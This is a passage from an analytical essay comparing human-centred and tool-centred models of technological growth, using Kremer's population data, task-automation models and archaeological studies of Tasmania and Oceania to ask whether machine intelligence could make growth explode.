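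The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), describes new technologies as combinations of existing ones, so each addition to the toolset increases what people can build next. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant growth*, turned a similar idea into a growth model, in which researchers combine old ideas much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 ideas can form 499,500. Weitzman argues that with so many possibilities, growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to process them into usable form.

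That supports the tool-centred model if the processing mostly requires laboratories, prototypes and factories. But if it mostly requires judging which of half a million combinations deserve a prototype, thinking is still the limit, and machines that could judge well would remove it.

An explosion in possible combinations doesn't necessarily make growth explode, either. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats ideas as random draws of varying quality. Ten ingredients can form about 1,000 combinations, and twenty can form about a million. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very high values are rare, the best of 1,000 combinations will on average be about 7.5 times as good as a typical one, and the best of a million about 14 times as good. So a thousandfold increase in combinations roughly doubles the quality of the best idea. Steady exponential growth in the number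 of ingredients can then produce steady exponential growth in productivity.

### Many tasks, all of them needed

Economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones provide the closest formal relative of the tool-centred model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They divide production into many tasks that complement one another. Machines do a share β (beta) of the tasks and people do the rest. If σ is 0.5, and machines and people each spread evenly over their own tasks, then

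output = A / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

K is the number of machines, L the number of workers and A general productivity. The shares are squared because a larger share of tasks carries more weight in production and also spreads the same machines or workers more thinly.

Output can't exceed A · L / (1 − β)², however many machines there are. The table sets output to 1 when people do everything.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Highest possible output with unlimited machines |
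|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit |

The ceiling rises because people who lose one task move to those that remain. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by about 2 percent a year, and output can grow at that rate indefinitely. Machines do an ever larger share of the tasks without growth speeding up, and Vinding expects this pattern to continue. People can also keep earning a constant share of income, because work on their shrinking set of tasks stays scarce while machine work becomes abundant.

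The same model allows explosive growth if β reaches 100 percent. The formula then becomes A · K, so output is proportional to the number of machines, and part of that output becomes more machines. Growth could then jump from 2 percent a year to 40 percent, the rate in the economy whose equipment reproduces itself. If A also keeps improving, the growth rate keeps rising. In versions where machines do all the research too, output can become infinite in finite time. Aghion and his co-authors present these as possibilities to analyse rather than forecasts, and discuss bottlenecks that AI might not be able to resolve.

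So the model's long period of steady growth looks like Vinding's, but the bottleneck throughout that period is human work. The model gives his prediction for the time after machines can do everything people do only if it includes an essential input that neither people nor machines can multiply quickly. Energy or the equipment for making advanced chips might be such an input. If a tenth of all tasks depended on a fixed supply of it, a ceiling like the one in the 90 percent row would remain even after machines had replaced every worker. But that ceiling might be high. An economy that starts at a hundredth of its maximum can double six times before reaching it, and the early doublings could be fast.

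### Taking away the engines

Vinding argues that if engines or telecommunications had suddenly disappeared in 1950, growth could not have resumed until people had reinvented and redeployed them. But an input can be indispensable without being the bottleneck.

Suppose output depends on engines, telephones and skilled people, with equal weights and a σ of 0.5. The quantities in the table are invented.

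| Input | Units available | Output if it vanishes | Rise in output if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 10 | 0 | 4% |
| Telephones | 5 | 0 | 8% |
| Skilled people | 1 | 0 | 62.5% |

All three inputs are equally necessary, but skilled people are by far the scarcest. Swapping the quantities of engines and people would make engines the bottleneck without changing the third column. Vinding himself writes that humans and machines are both necessary, so removing the people would also have halted growth.

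Suddenly removing a technology also exaggerates how much an economy depends on it in the long run. By 1950 people had built cities, farms and armies around the engine. A world that had never had engines would have developed around something else. It might have been considerably poorer, but it wouldn't have faced the disruption that the world of 1950 would have faced if it had suddenly lost its engines.

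For 1950, it would be more useful to compare the effects of 10 percent more engines with those of 10 percent more engineers. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about researchers with accelerated brains is of this kind, although he could only guess at the result. The removal experiment does show that thought alone doesn't produce growth, but few supporters of the human-centred model believe it does.

### Can new technologies get round the limits?

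Vinding also argues that many important technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors, pumps, hydroelectric plants and power lines often operate at around 90 percent efficiency, so even perfect efficiency would raise their output by only about 11 percent. Signals already travel round the Earth at close to the speed of light. Solar cells have become more than 40 times as efficient since the late 1800s, but their efficiency can now at most roughly double. Further growth in such areas has to come from building more of the same equipment.

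The commenter who defended explosive growth replied that most progress comes from new technologies. Fusion, for example, might supply far more energy even if no motor or power line ever improved again. He added that someone in AD 0 could have dismissed farming, cities and trade as unrepeatable gains and wrongly expected slower growth. Another commenter thought Vinding had picked unusually mature technologies. When it is 10°C colder outside than indoors, a heat pump could in theory deliver 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but actual heat pumps deliver about four. A typical field turns about 0.1 percent of sunlight into food, and rock crushing is about 1 percent efficient.

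Vinding answered that he hadn't meant his examples to represent all technology. He agreed that there was plenty of room for growth in absolute terms, but doubted that anyone could achieve it explosively fast. He thought the comparison with AD 0 failed because people then had not run into limits as fundamental as the speed of light, and growth did not fall afterwards as it has since 1960.

His reply leaves open how fast an economy could grow by building more of what it already has. In the example where growth reaches 40 percent a year, machines never improve. Growth could therefore be explosive even if motors were already near-perfect, provided that the next million cost no more than the last million. Vinding expects costs to rise, because efficiency gains have helped pay for past expansion and will become rarer. That is plausible for anything that depends on scarce ores or good sites, but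 how quickly costs would rise is an empirical question that can't be settled from the efficiency limits.

The commenter argued that scaling could be rapid if machines that take days to build replaced people. In his example, an older technology becomes 5 percent more capable each year, and its use grows by 10 percent a year. A newer technology is still behind but becomes 20 percent more capable each year. Once it overtakes the older one, he expected growth in use to rise from 10 percent to more than 20 percent, perhaps after a delay while firms build capacity. He conceded that this would only be faster growth, not an explosion. An explosion would also require the machines to keep producing innovations, such as more efficient software.

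Vinding replied that innovations per person have been falling. If robots came to make up the working population and their number continued to grow by about 12 percent a year, a falling rate of innovation per robot would keep total growth from exceeding 12 percent. But 12 percent growth would double the world economy about every six years, which would hardly be a continuation of the present trend.

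A third commenter suggested a limit that better machines might not remove. People would still have to decide what they want, and they take time to consider and adopt new products. In the task model, choosing would be a permanent human task, so output would still have a ceiling. The first commenter accepted that such limits might exist, but saw no reason to think present output was near them.

### Many systems, fast growth

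Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler agree with Vinding that progress will probably be distributed across many AI systems and industries that develop together. They doubt that a single AI will improve itself until it leaves everyone else behind. Yet they think explosive growth is quite likely. Hanson's economy of emulated brains would be an example of such growth.

A network of tools can therefore grow slowly or quickly, depending on how fast its slowest essential parts can multiply. Vinding comes close to saying this when he reduces the question of whether intelligence can explode to whether the economy can. He acknowledges that growth rates have risen sharply in the past. Hanson takes those accelerations as a sign that an even faster period of growth may follow, but Vinding gives more weight to the decline in growth rates since 1960.

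## Where the two models predict different data, and where they predict the same

The human-centred and tool-centred models both fit into one equation, in which they differ by a single number. Let H be the amount of human thinking that goes into research (including any machine work that fully replaces it), T the amount of tools, and a the weight of the human limit. Research effort is then

E = 1 / (a/H + (1 − a)/T)

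This is the earlier formula for thinking and tools, with σ still at 0.5 but with weights that can differ. E replaces L in the idea production function. A supporter of the human-centred model would set the weight a near 1, say 0.9. Someone who sees human cognition as one of ten equally important inputs would set it at 0.1. The table starts from H = T = 1, where E is 1 in both cases.

| Change | E if a = 0.9 (human-centred) | E if a = 0.1 (tool-centred) |
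|---|---|---|
| Thinking rises tenfold, tools stay the same | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Tools rise tenfold, thinking stays the same | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Thinking rises tenfold, tools eightfold | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Both rise tenfold | 10 | 10 |

In the last row a makes no difference, because a/10 and (1 − a)/10 always add up to a tenth. This holds at any σ, as long as doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Historical evidence can therefore distinguish the models only where human thinking and tools changed by very different proportions. When thinking rises tenfold and tools eightfold, the predictions differ by about a fifth, which is less than most historical estimates could detect.

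Vinding would probably reject the simplification of treating all tools as one input, since he thinks energy, instruments, materials and machinery each set their own limits. Suppose thinking and nine kinds of tool each have a weight of 0.1. A tenfold rise in any one of these ten inputs then raises research effort by only 10 percent. This version predicts that no single advance transforms growth, whether a steam engine or a thinking machine. Evidence that one kind of tool had transformed growth by itself would count against this version too.

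### Why the Malthusian era fits both

For most of history, people and tools grew together. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, tries to explain why living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, despite better technology and a much larger population, and then rose dramatically in less than two centuries. As long as living standards stay flat, a feedback loop driven by people and one driven by tools produce exactly the same curve.

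To see why, let income per person stay at Kremer's level ȳ, so that a population of N produces

Y = ȳ · N

Suppose that people keep tools worth a constant multiple s of a year's output. Then

T = s · Y = s · ȳ · N

In Kremer's loop, the growth rate of technology is g · N. In a loop driven by tools it is h · T, where h is the contribution of one unit of tools. Substituting for T gives

h · T = (h · s · ȳ) · N

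The product of the constants h, s and ȳ plays the same role as g. Both loops make the growth rate of technology proportional to population, so they give the same hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at the same date. A mixture of the two also gives this curve, because E is proportional to N for any value of a.

If the value of tools per person stays constant, even accurate population figures can't show whether people or tools are responsible for faster growth. Kremer's slope implies that each additional billion people raises the annual growth of technology by about 0.17 percentage points. If everyone owned tools worth $100, each additional billion people would bring another $100 billion of tools, and the same increase in growth could be due to the tools.

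The assumption that tools stay in proportion to output is reasonable. Suppose tools earn 30 percent of all income, and people keep adding tools until the return falls to 10 percent a year. Tools will then be worth three years' output, whether the population is a million or a billion. Kremer considers this kind of adjustment in a footnote and finds that adding capital to his model doesn't substantially change the analysis.

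According to an estimate Vinding cites, income per person was about 50 percent higher in 1500 than in 20,000 BC. Kremer's estimates put world population at 3.34 million in 25,000 BC and 425 million in 1500, a 127-fold rise. Together, these figures imply that output grew roughly 190-fold, and tools did too if they kept pace with output. The difference between 127-fold growth in population and 190-fold growth in tools could in principle distinguish the models, but nobody knows prehistoric populations or incomes well enough to use it.

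A statistical analysis of world output since 10,000 BC, published by Open Philanthropy, avoids the problem by using a single variable, the size of the economy, to determine the economy's growth rate. The idea is that people reinvest output in things that produce more output, such as children, education or office buildings. The resulting curve is a special case of standard growth models, so it has some basis in theory. But a good fit shows only that some kind of reinvestment made growth accelerate, not whether it was reinvestment in children or in buildings.

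### What changes once incomes rise

When income per person starts to rise, the number of tools grows faster than the population. If population grows by 1 percent a year and income per person by 2 percent, then after 70 years there are twice as many people and about eight times as many tools. Research effort is 2.2 times its original level if a is 0.9, and 6.2 times if a is 0.1. The models' estimates now differ by a factor of almost three, so data from the last two centuries could be far more informative about which model is right than data from the twenty thousand years before.

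The slowdown since 1960 is hard for both models to explain, though. In a purely tool-driven loop, the growth rate of technology is h · T and nothing limits how good or how numerous tools can become. The demographic transition broke Kremer's loop but wouldn't break this one, because richer people who have fewer children can still buy more machines. Output would keep rising with technology, tools would keep rising with output, and growth would keep accelerating even if population stopped growing. Kremer rejects a similar model, in which the growth rate of technology rises with the level of technology and doesn't depend on population, as inconsistent with modern data.

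A supporter of the tool-centred model can explain the slowdown by adding ceilings, as Vinding does for motors, power lines and other mature technologies. They can also assume that ideas get harder to find, but the assumption must be strong. Suppose population is fixed, λ is 1, and tools and output both rise in proportion to technology. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^φ, so it falls only if φ is below zero, which means each discovery makes the next one harder to find with the same effort. In the human-centred model with a fixed population, the growth rate falls for any φ below 1.

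The slowdown could also arise because people have become the scarce input. If tools multiply while the number of people stays the same, people eventually replace tools as the bottleneck, and further tools add less and less, even though *a* never changes.

Kremer suggests a shift in the opposite direction as one possible explanation for why productivity growth was stable after the Second World War. Invention may have stopped being the key constraint and been replaced by "rival" factors, which only a limited number of people can use at once, such as machines or land. Automation could cause a similar shift by reducing *a* itself, as machines take over thinking that people used to do. Whether people become more or less of a bottleneck then depends on whether automation lowers *a* faster than the accumulation of tools makes people scarce. Evidence from 1800 may therefore be a poor guide to which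 input limits growth now.

### Patterns that could tell the models apart

The table lists some cases in which the predictions differ. The percentages come from the equation, with H and T both starting at 1.

| Pattern | Human-centred model (a = 0.9) | Tool-centred model (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Population rises while the total stock of tools stays fixed | Technology improves much faster | Technology improves slightly faster |
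| A third of the people die and all equipment survives | Research effort falls by 31 percent and recovers only as the population does | Research effort falls by 5 percent |
| Half the equipment is lost and everyone survives | Research effort falls by 9 percent | Research effort falls by 47 percent and recovers only as people rebuild the equipment |
| Machines surpass people at a thinking task | Growth rises, by more if the task took up much of people's thinking time | Growth rises a little, then other inputs hold it back |
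| Income share of the scarce input | Skilled people earn a large share | Owners of equipment, energy and materials earn a large share |
| Timing of slowdowns | After the number of researchers starts to grow more slowly, across many fields at once | After important tools approach their limits, at different times in different fields |

A fair test of the comparison in the top row needs two societies with the same total stock of tools, so that if one has twice as many people, each person there has half as many tools. Matching the societies on income per person is not enough, because the one with twice as many people would probably have twice as many tools as well.

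After a disaster, the initial loss of output depends on how much the destroyed input matters, while the speed of recovery depends largely on how quickly people can replace it. Survivors may be able to rebuild a factory within two years, especially if they still have the plans, but a newborn child needs two decades to become an engineer. So if a country recovers soon after losing its machines, the machines may have been unimportant, or they may have been essential but easy to replace.

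Income shares are available for many countries and years. A large share for skilled people today is good evidence that they are scarce today, but both the human-centred and the tool-centred weights can produce it. If each input earns what an additional unit of it contributes, people at the start receive 90 percent of research income in the human-centred case and 10 percent in the tool-centred case. After a tenfold rise in tools alone, their share in the tool-centred case rises to 53 percent.

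### Causes that run both ways

Most historical evidence is correlational, and population and technology affect each other. *Population, Population Density, and Technological Change* traces these two effects in Kremer's model to Malthus and the economist Ester Boserup, and proposes a version with population density that is meant to explain the same patterns better.

Unlike Kremer, Boserup argued that people adopt new methods when the old ones can no longer feed them all, so population matters because it creates need. Kremer doubts this explanation because incomes and the rate of invention rose together over most of history, whereas Boserup's argument implies that better-off people should put less effort into inventing. A correlation between population and invention is compatible with both accounts, and also with a loop driven by tools, in which better equipment produced the inventions and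 the extra people were only a consequence.

Comparisons between countries don't solve the problem. Kremer considers the possibility that people become more inventive as they get richer, quite possibly because they can afford better equipment. Suppose each person's inventiveness rises with the square of income, and a war or a change in tastes leaves one country with twice the population of another at the same level of technology. With α at two thirds, people in the more populous country are about 21 percent poorer and individually less inventive, but its total invention is still 26 percent higher. If inventiveness rises with the fourth power of income, its total invention is 21 percent lower.

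In both cases, improving technology makes population grow over the centuries, income per person stays at ȳ, and total invention rises in proportion to population. Kremer's model is therefore consistent with either a positive or a negative relation between population and invention across countries. A test can tell the two models apart only if something unrelated to technology changes the number of people or the stock of tools, and the researcher knows what happened to the other input.

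### The last human skill

Vinding argues that if human thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have sped up as computers took over more of that thinking. But he acknowledges a version of the model in which growth explodes only when machines surpass people at the right set of skills, perhaps including strategic planning and writing code.

A simple case shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose research needs ten thinking skills in equal amounts, and σ between them is close to zero, so the scarcest skill limits the rest. Machines then take over one skill after another and can supply as much of each as anyone wants.

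| Skills that machines have taken over | Thinking (H) if people can't switch skills | Thinking (H) if people move to the remaining skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | no limit | no limit |

If people can't switch, machines can take over nine of the ten skills without any effect on growth. Seventy years of computers without an acceleration would then be no evidence against the human-centred model, because it predicts no acceleration until machines acquire the last skill. The explosion would also come without warning. But it is extreme to assume that people can't switch, since a physicist who no longer has to do long calculations by hand can usually spend the time on something else, such as designing the next experiment.

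If people can switch, the gains arrive gradually and depend on how much thinking time machines save. If arithmetic took 5 percent of researchers' time, automating it would raise H by about 5 percent, which would be hard to notice in growth statistics. Going from eight automated skills to nine, however, doubles H. This may answer Vinding's question of why surpassing people at further skills should raise growth more than surpassing them at calculation did. The answer works only if a is large, because when a is 0.1, even unlimited thinking raises research effort by just 11 percent.

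The threshold version would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance which skills mattered and how much research time each took. Otherwise, whenever a milestone fails to raise growth, they can name another skill that machines still lack. Similarly, if growth does speed up, supporters of the tool-centred model can call it temporary and name another input that will soon become scarce.

That reply isn't necessarily an excuse. Cunningham and colleagues derive temporary "growth spurts" in AI development from an equation of the same form as the one for E. In their example, the total computing required is the sum of what two necessary processes use, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Progress on that process speeds up development at first, but the effect fades towards zero as the other process comes to use nearly all the computing. In the tool-centred case above, the first doubling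 of thinking raises research effort by 5 percent, nearly half the most that more thinking could ever add. A few years of faster growth after a breakthrough in AI would therefore fit either model.

### Models that can fit almost anything

Economists can also adjust σ, and a single observation can't determine both σ and a. Suppose thinking rises tenfold while tools stay the same, and research effort turns out to be 5.3 times as high. This result fits a = 0.9 with σ = 0.5, but it also fits a = 0.72 with σ = 1. If thinking rose a hundredfold, research effort would be 9.2 times as high in the first case and about 28 times as high in the second. As thinking kept increasing, research effort would approach 10 times its original level in the first case and grow without limit in the second. Even a perfect historical experiment could therefore leave the effect of vastly more machine thinking unknown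 if it involved only a modest change in thinking.

Estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find also depend on the choice of model. If technology improves by 2 percent a year and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent, the return to research is one half, counting only people. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth of all inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. If half the money went to equipment, and its quantity grew by 10 percent a year, research effort would grow by 7 percent and the return would fall to 0.29. A supporter of the human-centred model could thus conclude from the same figures that researchers are more productive than a supporter of the tool-centred model would think.

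Political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini think choices of this kind dominate the debate about AI. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about the history of technology, and much less about the machines. They identify three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer and that, in their view, nobody can answer by scientific proof. The questions are whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how long a stretch of history a forecast should draw on, and whether technological progress will stagnate, continue steadily or accelerate. They describe the last as a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that innovations have to overcome.

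Their best example is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. The two shapes are hard to tell apart early on, because a quantity on a standard S-curve still grows at nine tenths of its initial rate when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. The ceiling is hard to estimate even for something as simple as internet use. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve that levelled off at about 72 percent of people, though he didn't offer it as a firm forecast. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92 percent and still rising.

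A curve fitted to past growth can't show when the growth will end. But researchers can use the history of technology to investigate whether losing people slows invention more than losing equipment, without settling how the whole curve will continue. Describing growth as a race between innovations and bottlenecks leaves open whether the bottlenecks are people or tools.

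## Twelve thousand years of acceleration and what population explains

Vinding's first historical argument against the human-centred model rests on the fact that people went from stone tools to spacecraft in about 12,000 years with much the same brains. In Kremer's figures, world population grew by 0.0045 percent a year around 10,000 BC and by 0.58 percent a year in the first half of the 1800s, nearly 130 times as fast. If population could rise only as technology allowed, technological progress must have sped up too, and largely unchanged brains can't explain that acceleration.

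This counts against the claim that better minds drove past growth, but not against the claim that more minds did. Between 10,000 BC and 1800, the population rose from about 4 million to 900 million, or 225-fold. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, we would expect technology to accelerate as the population grew, even with unchanged brains.

The argument has a gap even against the quality version. Vinding distinguishes cognitive talent, such as the capacity to learn mathematics, from cognitive ability, such as knowing some. Talent may not have improved, but ability has, since people can now do long division, which nobody could in 10,000 BC. A supporter of the quality version could say that teaching made minds better and so accelerated growth. That wouldn't help Good's argument much, though, because his machine is supposed to have more talent than people, and the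 past 12,000 years contain no example of that.

### World population and its growth rate

Kremer tested the number-of-minds version on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, comparing the population at the start of each period with its average growth rate until the next date. The growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts, and accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population, population would have grown at a steady rate unrelated to its size.

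The slope hardly changes if the data start in 200 BC, or if long periods, whose averages are less noisy, get more weight. With that weighting, however, the line accounts for only 62 percent of the variation. Three other sets of population estimates give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. Kremer also estimated the exponent on population rather than assuming it, and found values between 0.9 and 1.4, where 1 means growth is exactly proportional to population.

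These results are weaker evidence about prehistory than the 92 percent suggests. Around 4000 BC, when there were 7 million people, the line implies growth of about 0.004 percent a year. Kremer's data show 0.069 percent, nearly 19 times as much. A population that followed the line from 4 million people in 10,000 BC would have needed about 47,000 years to reach 170 million, but the actual population reached it in 10,000 years. Such errors barely affect the regression's fit because they amount to a few hundredths of a percentage point of annual growth. The early figures are also shaky, and Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, considers most data on premodern growth extremely unreliable.

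Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that population is the cause. Kremer considers a model in which population has no effect on invention and technology growth depends only on existing technology, with φ equal to 4 in the idea production function. The growth rate of technology then rises with the cube of its level. With α at two thirds, population also rises with the cube of technology, so its growth rate is again proportional to its size and the curve looks the same. Kremer rejects this model because it implies that technology should now improve eight times as fast as it did at the end of the Second World War, since technology has roughly doubled, and it doesn't. He finds a model in which research needs people more plausible than one in which φ was about 4 for most of history and recently fell below 1.

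His objection is weaker against a loop driven by tools. Before industrialisation, such a loop behaves as if φ were 4, because the stock of tools grows along with population. Once population stops responding, doubling technology only doubles the stock of tools, so growth should double rather than rise eightfold. Even this predicts faster growth than the modern record shows. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, and Kremer is sure that it did not exceed 3.5 percent in the twentieth.

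Population may also explain only part of the acceleration even if the number of inventors matters. In a simulation by Charles Jones, the number of new ideas per year rises 110,000-fold, or about 17 doublings, between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108 (about 7 doublings) and the help that old ideas give to new ones for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 (about 8 doublings) comes from better property rights, by which Jones means the share of resources that goes to rewarding inventors. This split is only as reliable as the model, but it shows that institutions could explain the largest share of the change even if Kremer's mechanism is real.

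### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test compares places instead of dates. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact among the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Australia and Tasmania. If all five began with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest.

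| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Density the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

By 1500 the ranking of five regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, with the cities and elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, and then Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. Tasmania was fourth. Its people lacked the Australians' boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools, according to the geographer Jared Diamond's Discover article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, on which Kremer relies. Flinders Island was last, and its people died out about 4,000 years after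 the sea cut them off. If every order were equally likely, the chance that the technological ranking would match the ranking by land area would be 1 in 120.

The predicted densities come from solving the model's equation for population growth, which gives

1 / N(t) = 1 / N(0) − k · t

N(0) is a region's population in 10,000 BC, t is the number of years since then and k is the slope that the first test estimated. Kremer assumed that every region started with the world's average density of 0.03 people per square kilometre, and chose k so that the Old World reached its actual density in 1500. The model then correctly predicts that density would hardly change in Australia or Tasmania. It also captures the uneven effect of size on density. Australia is more than 100 times as large as Tasmania but had a similar density, while the Old World is 11 times as large as Australia and had more than 150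 times its density.

The Americas fit badly, since their actual density was more than six times the predicted density. The value of k also has to be 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the slope from the first test. Kremer suggests that there may have been 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, and that sub-Saharan Africa perhaps ought to count as a separate region. With both changes, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2. That is much closer, but the size of the change shows how much the results depend on poorly known starting figures.

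The Tasmanian figure is uncertain too. In 1833 the newspaper owner Henry Melville put the island's population before European contact at 20,000. That would be about 0.29 people per square kilometre, 11 times Australia's density and close to that of the Americas.

Larger regions are also likely to look more advanced for a statistical reason. They have more societies, and the most advanced of many will usually surpass the most advanced of a few, even if no society learns from another. Kremer judges the Americas by the Aztecs and Maya, who were among the most advanced of a great many societies there, whereas Tasmania had far fewer societies to choose from.

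### Do larger groups have more tools?

Archaeologists and anthropologists have studied the same question in much smaller societies. Joseph Henrich, one of the main proponents of the collective-brain thesis, built a model in 2004 to explain Tasmania, which had about 4,000 people in the eighteenth century according to Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes*. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the old one. Most do worse, but a few do better, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who does. On average, the skill of the best member changes from one generation to the next by

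b · (0.577 + ln N) − c

Here c is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, b is how much learners vary, N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The skill decays in any group of fewer than about 4,500 people if c is nine times b, and fewer than about 1,700 if c is eight times b. A group of 4,000 would therefore keep improving at the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

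Because of the logarithm, extra people help much less in this model than in Kremer's. For the easier skill, a society of 400 million improves about 14 times as fast per generation as a society of 4,000. In Kremer's model, the larger society's technology would grow 100,000 times as fast. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but evidence that small groups lose skills does not support the claim that invention rises in proportion to population.

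Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticise Henrich's assumptions and his account of Tasmania. In many small societies children seem to learn mostly from their parents, and simulations in which everyone copies a parent show no link between population and skill. People who lose their best teacher can also practise more to compensate. The only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up are bone points, which they made by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. They kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make.

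That is a strong objection to Henrich, whose argument requires that the Tasmanians lost complex skills. It is a weaker objection to Kremer, whose argument requires only that they gained new ones more slowly than larger populations did.

Tests across many societies have given mixed results. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the kinds of fishing gear that ten island societies used around the time of early European contact. They also counted the parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. A line fitted to the logarithms of Kline and Boyd's figures implies about 21 percent more kinds of tool for each doubling of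 population.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 groups of farmers and herders. Differences in population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool a group had, and 39 percent of the variation in how complex the tools were. Both relationships remained after the researchers allowed for environmental risk, the danger that a food source will fail. But *Tool use as adaptation* reports that when the same researchers studied hunter-gatherers in North America, environmental risk best explained the differences in tools. People who can't count on one source of food may need specialised tools for several.

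Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Two of them, Kline and Boyd's and the one on farmers and herders, supported an effect of population, and six did not. Mark Collard worked on both the farmer study and the critical review, so the disagreement isn't simply between two camps defending their own data.

The six-to-two count still overstates the case against population. A small study that finds no effect may have missed a real one, particularly if the effect is logarithmic and the groups are similar in size. Head count may also be the wrong measure. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that when many people learn from one teacher, the group can behave like a much smaller one. Conversely, a band of 50 on a continent may be able to learn from thousands of neighbours. Kline and Boyd chose islands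 because earlier studies on continents, which found no effect, had no data on contact between groups.

The contrast between farmers and hunter-gatherers is the most informative result. One possible explanation is that people who move camp every few weeks can own only what they can carry, so transport would be the bottleneck and more people would not produce a larger toolkit. Farmers who stay in one place don't have that limit. One of the six studies did find that mobility mattered, along with environmental risk.

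For earlier prehistory the evidence is weaker. Powell and colleagues attributed the more elaborate tools and ornaments of the Upper Palaeolithic, which appeared in different regions at different times over the last 100,000 years or so, to growing populations. Vaesen and colleagues reply that, according to newer genetic estimates, Africa's population was shrinking and Europe's was at a historic low when the change took place in each region. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) argues more broadly against explaining such changes by population. Since the older and newer genetic estimates conflict, neither side can rely heavily on them.

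An experiment with paper planes avoids the problem of unknown population sizes. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, each new participant could study planes made by one, two or four predecessors. Participants with more predecessors saw a greater variety of planes, including better ones. But flight distances improved over the generations only when participants had a single predecessor, perhaps because several designs were too much to remember. A paper plane is so simple that people working alone improved about as much, so the result may not apply to more complex technology such as canoes. Still, the experiment shows that access to more ideas isn't enough if people can't process them.

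### People, land and tools rise together

Even where larger populations clearly have better technology, their size may not be the reason. The Old World had more people, but it also had more kinds of plants, animals and minerals. By Diamond's count, 13 of the 14 large mammals domesticated before modern times came from Eurasia, and the other came from South America. An ox that pulls a plough is a tool in the sense used here, and the Aztecs had no animal that could do the same work.

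Moderate advantages of this kind have large effects in Kremer's model, where doubling productivity eventually supports eight times as many people. The Old World was about 13 times as densely populated as the Americas, which the model can explain if the Old World's technology, crops and animals were together only 2.4 times as productive. Better wild species might account for much of that gap, even if people invented things equally fast in both places.

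Tools also increase population directly. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* gives agriculture and medicine as examples of innovations that change population size, although most models of cultural evolution treat it as fixed. The model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* does not. When separate groups in the model combine their inventions, some of the results let the land support more people, and the larger population can then maintain more inventions. Population and toolkit size would be closely related in such a society, but a survey could not show which came first.

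Larger societies might also have better technology because they can support full-time smiths and carpenters, who have more practice and better equipment than people who have to do everything themselves. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two supporting studies allowed for this specialisation. Technology could improve in this way even as the number of people who know a craft falls.

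The regional comparison still adds to the world series, in which population, tools and knowledge all rise over time, so their effects are hard to separate. The separate regions had the same 11,500 years, and Kremer assumes that they began with similar technology. If technology improved with time alone, they should have reached about the same level. They didn't, which is evidence that something about a region's size matters, whether its number of people, its number of species or the variety of its environments.

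Comparing regions by their populations in 10,000 BC can't show whether people or tools matter more, because a region with ten times as many people probably also had ten times as many axes, boats and fires. Kremer's cases of renewed contact have the same problem. Britain fell behind after the sea separated it from Europe around 5500 BC. Immigrants then brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, so new people and new tools arrived together.

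### A test that separates people from toolkits

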